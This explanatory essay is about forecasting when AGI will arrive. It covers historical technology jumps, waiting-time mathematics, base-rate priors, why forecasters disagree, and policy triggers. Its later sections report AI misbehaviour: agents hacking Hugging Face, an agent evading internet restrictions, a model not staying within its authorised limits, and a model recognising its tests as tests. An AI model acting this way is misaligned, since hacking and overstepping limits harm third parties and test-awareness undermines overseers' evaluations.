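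On average, each trend had a clear 100-year jump about once in a thousand years, which is roughly a 1 per cent chance per decade. AI Impacts (2019) treats its findings as a loose upper bound because it looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, gathering about ninety suggestions, many of them from people who answered its questions on Facebook and Quora. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of the trends in AI Impacts' sample. However, most of the jumps occurred after 1800, so an average that includes ancient pyramids may be too low for modern technology.

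The two studies don't show that sudden change in AI is as unlikely as the figure of 1 per cent a decade suggests, because both measure jumps against the previous pace of progress, and AI's pace is very fast. A new model with ten times the time horizon of the best existing one would astonish people, but at METR's long-run rate of a doubling every 207 days, that is less than two years of progress and wouldn't count even as a ten-year jump. To make a ten-year jump from a 12-hour horizon, a model would need a horizon of about 1,200 working years. A technology that improves this quickly could change the world within a year or two while still progressing at its usual rate.

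Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany a lasting change in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the main danger for a forecaster after a breakthrough is to assume that progress will return to its old rate.

### Three surprises in AI

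In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The winners' error rate had been about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 15. At the earlier pace of about 2.4 points a year, that improvement would have taken more than four years. Grace also puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend, though two earlier contests are too few to establish a trend.

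AlexNet's method was a bigger surprise than its score. Stuart Russell told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that most people would not have expected engineers could train a network with a thousand layers and 20 million elements. After 2012, most of the field switched to neural networks. A chart of error rates could show that AlexNet was unusually good, but not that engineers would soon use its method to translate languages.

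AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, about a decade before many experts had expected it. In this case, measured strength did jump. DeepMind's own ratings put the single-machine version about 950 points above the best commercial program, and the multi-machine version about 1,200 points above it. A 950-point gap means the weaker player should win about one game in 240.

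Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued at the time that much of AlphaGo's gain was to be expected, given how much more hardware and effort had gone into it. There was also a warning in late 2014, when two research teams published neural networks that predicted expert players' moves well enough to beat simple Go programs. Specialists who read those papers had more than a year's notice, while everyone else first heard of AlphaGo in January 2016.

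Whether GPT-3 arrived without warning depends on what one measures. OpenAI described the model in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and its loss was almost exactly what the scaling laws of that time predicted. But some abilities appeared abruptly. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for a version with 13 billion parameters. Public attention didn't jump until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the underlying technology was two and a half years old.

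Scott Aaronson admits that he failed to foresee the rise of deep learning, but he had some warning. Someone had told him about a similar idea, and he misjudged how likely it was to be right. He associated it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI to emerge once computers could match the brain's computing power. In a comment that New Savanna quotes, Aaronson recalls thinking this one of the stupidest ideas he had ever heard, because researchers might need centuries or millennia to work out what to do with the computing power. He now thinks it was more right than almost anyone imagined in 2000, though he adds that new ideas in network design mattered too.

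New Savanna compares the search for AGI to repairing a string of 10,000 Christmas lights wired so that none shines until every bulb works. Researchers have replaced some of the dead bulbs since 1956, but nobody knows whether two hundred or six thousand remain. If AGI is like this, it will arrive without warning. Existing models fit the comparison badly, though, because they already do a lot of useful work while lacking other abilities. The comparison could still apply to a single missing ability, such as learning on the job, which might be absent in one model and present in the next.

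### Whether anyone can predict new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that, because knowledge shapes history, nobody can scientifically predict the course of history either.

David Deutsch gave Walker the example of asking someone in 1900 what people would need to know to generate as much electricity as they wanted in 2000. Scientists had just discovered radioactivity and knew that atoms held a lot of energy, but nobody would have named the properties of uranium. A machine built in 1900 that was incapable of thinking about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks every line of research eventually needs some knowledge that nobody would have included in the plan.

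Popper and Deutsch argue convincingly that no one can predict the content of a discovery. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had, a detailed plan for reaching AGI will probably omit it. But people can predict that a problem will be solved before anyone knows the solution. Wells wrote about atomic bombs without knowing about fission, and mathematicians often expect someone to prove a conjecture long before they can see how.

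Forecasters can sometimes estimate timing too. An insurer doesn't know which of its customers will die this year, but it can predict the number well from past deaths. A forecaster who can't name the next discovery could look at how long comparable problems took to solve. This works less well for inventions, because an insurer has millions of similar customers, whereas people disagree about which inventions resemble AGI. The forecast will be rough, but Popper's argument doesn't rule it out.

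### The mathematics of waiting

The simplest model of a breakthrough is a constant hazard rate, in which the event is equally likely to happen in any year that it hasn't happened yet. If the average wait is 10 years, the chance that the breakthrough comes within t years is

1 − e^(−t/10)

If AGI is one idea away, and such ideas arrive at random and take ten years on average, there is a 10 per cent chance that it arrives within about one year and a 90 per cent chance that it arrives within about 23 years. Someone who believes this should take seriously both the possibility that AGI comes next year and the possibility that it takes more than two decades.

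The distribution changes a great deal if several ideas are missing. In the table, the waits for different ideas are independent.

| What is missing | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, with an average wait of 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| One idea, with an average wait of 15 years | 1.6 years | 10 years | 35 years |
| Three ideas in sequence, 5 years each on average | 5.5 years | 13 years | 27 years |
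| Three ideas that researchers can look for at once, 5 years each on average | 3 years | 8 years | 17 years |

The second and third rows both have an average wait of 15 years, but they differ sharply about the near future. One missing idea has about a 12 per cent chance of arriving within two years, while three in sequence have less than a 1 per cent chance of all doing so. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI could come suddenly is therefore about how many separate things are missing and whether each has to wait for the one before. (AI systems that speed up research could shorten all these waits.)

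Forecasting that AGI is always twenty years away can be consistent if the hazard rate is constant, but it makes less sense if AGI requires a sequence of steps. If three ideas are needed, one or two of them have probably been found after ten years without AGI, so the even-odds date should be closer. In the third row of the table, the median remaining wait falls from 13 years to 7 after those ten years, even if nobody can tell which steps are complete. A forecaster who believes in a sequence of steps but keeps saying "twenty years" needs to explain why the steps aren't getting done.

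### Seventy years without AGI

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows the hazard rate, which nobody does. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this situation in the eighteenth century. It starts by treating every yearly chance between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusts for the years observed so far. Under the rule, after n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (n + 2).

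Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since about 1956, so n is 70 and the chance for the next year is 1 in 72. To get the chance for the next ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each one:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

This rule gives about a 12 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. Under it, each year without AGI is evidence that the problem is hard, which it would not be if the yearly chance of success were already known. The date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived is now 71 years away, and after another ten years without AGI it would be 81 years away.

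Laplace's rule gives absurdly high odds at the start, when n is 0. In 1956, it would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Hardly anyone would have accepted those odds for such a difficult project.

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, set out to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). "Semi-informative" means that his method uses a few general facts about AI research, such as when it began and how fast it has grown, but nothing about how good current systems are. He replaced Laplace's 50 per cent with a more believable chance for the first year. To choose it, he looked at how often other ambitious efforts succeed, including attempts to prove famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle. If p is the chance for the first year, the chance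 of success in the next m years after n failures is

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance in the next 10 years, after 70 without it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

A more realistic starting point thus lowers the forecast considerably, but Davidson's other main change raises it. A year in the 1960s, when the field had few researchers and weak computers, shouldn't count for as much as a year in the 2020s, so he also ran versions that counted the amount of research or computing instead of calendar years. Both have grown so fast that the coming years account for a large share of the total. After weighing the different versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

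A method that ignores what AI systems can do is useful only as a starting point. Suppose a forecaster begins with an 8 per cent probability that AGI will arrive by 2036, then judges that the progress since 2021 was five times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 8:92 to 40:92, a probability of about 30 per cent. If she judges that the progress was only twice as likely, her probability rises to about 15 per cent.

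## Why people with the same evidence give different dates

Two forecasters can look at the same five years of AI progress and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 15 and 30 per cent, just because one gives that progress more weight. Different definitions of AGI widen the gap but don't fully explain it. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the field for RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for example, both worked at Epoch AI and compared their differing dates on a podcast it published.

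The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it. The human researchers corrected false citations and confused concepts in the drafts, and saw no sign that the errors favoured one conclusion. In any case, readers can easily check the finding about disagreement against what forecasters themselves say.

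### Capability, adoption and compounding

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to disputes over whether the current method can reach AGI or lacks something essential, how quickly people will adopt the technology, and how fast progress will compound once AI helps with AI research.

People often argue about one of these when they really disagree about another. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster answers a reader called Jim, who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. But Patel largely shares Jim's view of today's models. He has argued for a year and a half that their inability to learn as people do makes them less productive, and he doesn't think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will speed up AI research. Even if Jim's experience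 is typical of offices in 2026, it is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

If AGI only has to exist in a laboratory, slow adoption can delay it indirectly, by reducing the sales that help pay for chips. Someone who expects businesses to be slow to buy AI should probably expect somewhat slower technical progress too.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have disagreed in public for years. In 2023 they and Ajeya Cotra each estimated how long it would take before AI could do 99 per cent of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil still put AGI three decades away. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. He had moved more than 20 years closer to Kokotajlo's view, even though full automation is probably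 a harder standard than remote work.

When the two men met on Patel's podcast that month, Erdil said that what mainly separated them was how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". It would work like this:

1. A company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data from the real world.
2. Better AI systems get more research out of the same chips and data.
3. That research produces better AI systems, and the cycle repeats until efficiency has improved by many powers of ten.
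4. The company makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years, and said that Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Patel's written summary gives Erdil's estimate as around 20 per cent before 2029, a period of only about two years. If the risk is constant, Erdil's estimate in the conversation works out at only about 7 to 14 per cent before 2029, so he and Kokotajlo are further apart there than in the summary.

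They agree on much else. Kokotajlo accepts the common criticism that today's models need too much data to learn, but he expects faster research to solve that problem. Erdil expects many advances in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress will then accelerate a lot. Erdil could agree with him about the automation of research and still give a very different forecast if they disagreed about the acceleration. Suppose both gave a 75 per cent chance of full automation before 2029. If Kokotajlo then gave a 70 per cent chance that progress would accelerate a lot, his chance of both happening would be about 52 per cent. If Erdil gave 20 per cent for the same step, his would be 15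 per cent.

A disagreement about one probability can also shift a median by more than a decade. Suppose several forecasters all think that an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation by 2030, and that without one, full automation is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2060. They differ only on how likely the explosion is:

| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median year for full automation |
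|---|---|
| 0% | 2045 |
| 20% | 2041 |
| 40% | 2035 |
| 55% | 2030 or earlier |

The forecasters who gave 2041 and 2030 disagree only about how much research a company can get from a fixed set of chips, which is a factual question. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the research loop can't yet sustain itself, but its data are too weak to rule out either Erdil's or Kokotajlo's view.

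Waiting until 2029 won't settle the matter either. Suppose Erdil puts the probability of an intelligence explosion by then at 20 per cent and Kokotajlo puts it at 50. An observer who had trusted them equally should favour Erdil by only 1.6 to 1 (80 against 50) if no explosion happens, and Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 if one does. According to Patel's summary, both agree that the difference isn't huge and that either probability is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

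### Could, will and the missing error bars

Toby Ord has listed 14 mistakes people make about AGI dates. Several make disagreements look larger than they are, whichever method the forecaster used.

Some people forecast what could happen as if it will. In July 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent interval running from about three years to more than a century. He could truthfully say that it could arrive in 2029 and that it could take until after 2126, since he gives each extreme about a 10 per cent chance. Forecasts of what could happen also leave out people's choices. A company that could automate its research by a certain date might run short of money or decide that doing so is too dangerous.

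Another mistake is to repeat a forecast's central date without its error bars. Ord's 2038 and Kokotajlo's 2027 conflict less than they seem to, because Ord's interval is so wide that AI arriving in the late 2020s would only mildly surprise him.

Ord also criticises people who dismiss experts they disagree with. If a forecaster says 50 per cent and an equally well-informed colleague says 20, she needs a reason to think he is the one who is wrong. Without one, she should move towards his estimate, perhaps to 35 per cent. Ord treats the range of expert opinion as a reason to keep his own range wide. This is good advice for anyone who has to make a decision, but it causes problems when every forecaster follows it.

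### Herding in a small community

Suppose forecasters' private estimates typically differ from the group's average by ten years, and each forecaster moves halfway to the average before publishing. The published dates will typically differ from the average by only five years. The field will look much more certain to outsiders, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing two dates, one made before they saw other people's forecasts and one made after.

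The community is small enough for this to matter. Cotra works at METR, which produces the time horizons that Kokotajlo's group uses in its model. Sarma and colleagues thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on the RAND review, which covers Cotra's work, and also thank Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting early dates. One reader of the 2023 exchange placed his own view near the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's, which is about seven years for medians of 4 and 13 years.

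Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. They probably overstate this, since the people who answer surveys, bet on Metaculus and build forecasting models all see the same charts. In their review, they themselves criticise forecasting for relying on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and suggest bringing in historians of technology, cognitive scientists and econometricians.

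Herding, where forecasters follow one another, is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to shared news. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier. They had all seen METR's report on Anthropic, and many had also seen one another change their minds. But herding has limits here, because Kokotajlo and Erdil have known each other's arguments for years and still disagree.

### Who gains from which date

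Predicting an early date can help heads of AI companies attract investors and staff, but it can also cost them money if they call for restraint at the same time. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reported that investors sold shares after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed a slowdown in September 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list on the stock market. This financial risk makes the call for restraint more credible, although rules that apply to every company could also protect the leading companies from new rivals.

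Others profit from rapid development. Nvidia supplies chips to most AI companies, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become a leading opponent of a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. The most convenient forecast for people in this position is that AI will become enormously valuable soon but dangerous much later, if ever.

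Critics have incentives too. A scientist who has said for years that language models will fail looks foolish if they succeed, and one developing a rival method needs funders to believe that the present method is stuck. Safety advocates get more attention and donations when danger seems close. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, his post warning about superintelligence drew more than 70 million views, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. The blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #196* that people now trust him to distribute very large sums to causes he believes in.

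Motives don't predict dates very well, though. Erdil put AGI decades away while launching a company to automate all work, even though a distant date is unlikely to excite investors. Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up jobs at leading laboratories before they campaigned against them. Naam describes METR and Kokotajlo's group as honest and competent, even though he thinks their charts are badly misleading. Ignoring everyone with an interest in the answer would leave almost nobody to listen to, so it makes more sense to give extra weight to claims that outsiders can check and claims that go against the speaker's own interests.

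### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AGI, unlike one of an eclipse, can hasten or delay the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues note that influential models increasingly shape investment. If investors believe AGI will come early, they pay for more chips and researchers, which makes an early date more likely. This effect is strongest if AGI mainly needs more computing power, and much weaker if it needs an idea that more funding can't reliably produce.

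A frightening forecast can have the opposite effect, leading people to call for slower progress. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown so that safety work could keep up. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, his two main reasons were that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that he thought AI might soon be able to improve itself without human help. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, while President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

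Companies had already begun to pause some of their work:

- **August:** OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.
- **September:** OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

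None of this stopped new releases for long. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the first Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of its tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after news that it had shelved the previous version. Rodriguez argues that no company wants to slow down first because its rivals would take its customers and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

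By early December, Amodei had published a second essay, on what he wants from legislation, and OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded outside evaluators, according to thezvi. OpenAI also proposed tracking progress by the perplexity of its pretrained models. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the model's loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step. A limit based on perplexity would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress since 2024. Evaluators and a measure of progress also won't slow anyone down unless companies or governments agree on a limit.

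Pauses of a few weeks can't explain why forecasts differ by decades. But a binding agreement could delay AGI by years, so forecasters now have to predict politics as well as technology.

### Dates that assume full speed

Some of the most alarming forecasts deliberately leave out politics. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. But this forecast applies only if nobody slows down, and Christiano is campaigning for a slowdown. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

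To turn his forecast into a prediction, we also need the chance of a slowdown. Suppose that chance is 40 per cent, and a slowdown would cut the chance of superintelligence within the year from 33 per cent to 5 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 5, or about 22 per cent. Someone who held the same views about the technology but expected no slowdown would stay at 33 per cent.

Christiano also gives a reason why a slowdown might not come when it is most needed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes him as saying that a company that built a very powerful system and then held it back would risk having the system or the methods behind it stolen. That risk would pressure the company to keep going.

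If companies do slow down and no superintelligence appears, nobody can check Christiano's forecast, and nobody could have checked it if he had said 90 per cent either. It is still the right kind of forecast for someone deciding whether to slow down. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts like this, because officials can do little with a probability that doesn't show how their choices would change it. Their own analysis largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, though they accept that a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could stop the boom.

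### Planning without a date

Since forecasters are unlikely to agree soon, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of dates. They compare this with military planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely. Governments should also decide in advance which events will make them revise their plans. The review suggests that officials should rethink any plan based on a late date if AI can complete software projects that take people several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Other policies can wait for different evidence, and help for workers, for instance, can follow actual job losses.

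Choosing a trigger is easier than measuring whether it has been met. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August 2026 covers research work that Claude "led", which may not mean the same as "substantially automated". The review recommends that laboratories standardise this kind of monitoring. Until they do, a company could make a trigger occur earlier or later just by counting differently.

A more serious objection is that a trigger may come too late. Suppose AI research goes from half automated to fully automated in nine months, and a government needs two years to pass a law and hire people to enforce it. If the government waits for a trigger set at half automation, it will be ready 15 months after full automation. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend could come too late, and they treat this as a reason to hurry.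 Triggers therefore suit measures that a government can put in place within weeks, such as extra security checks. If a measure takes years, the government has to start on it while the experts still disagree.
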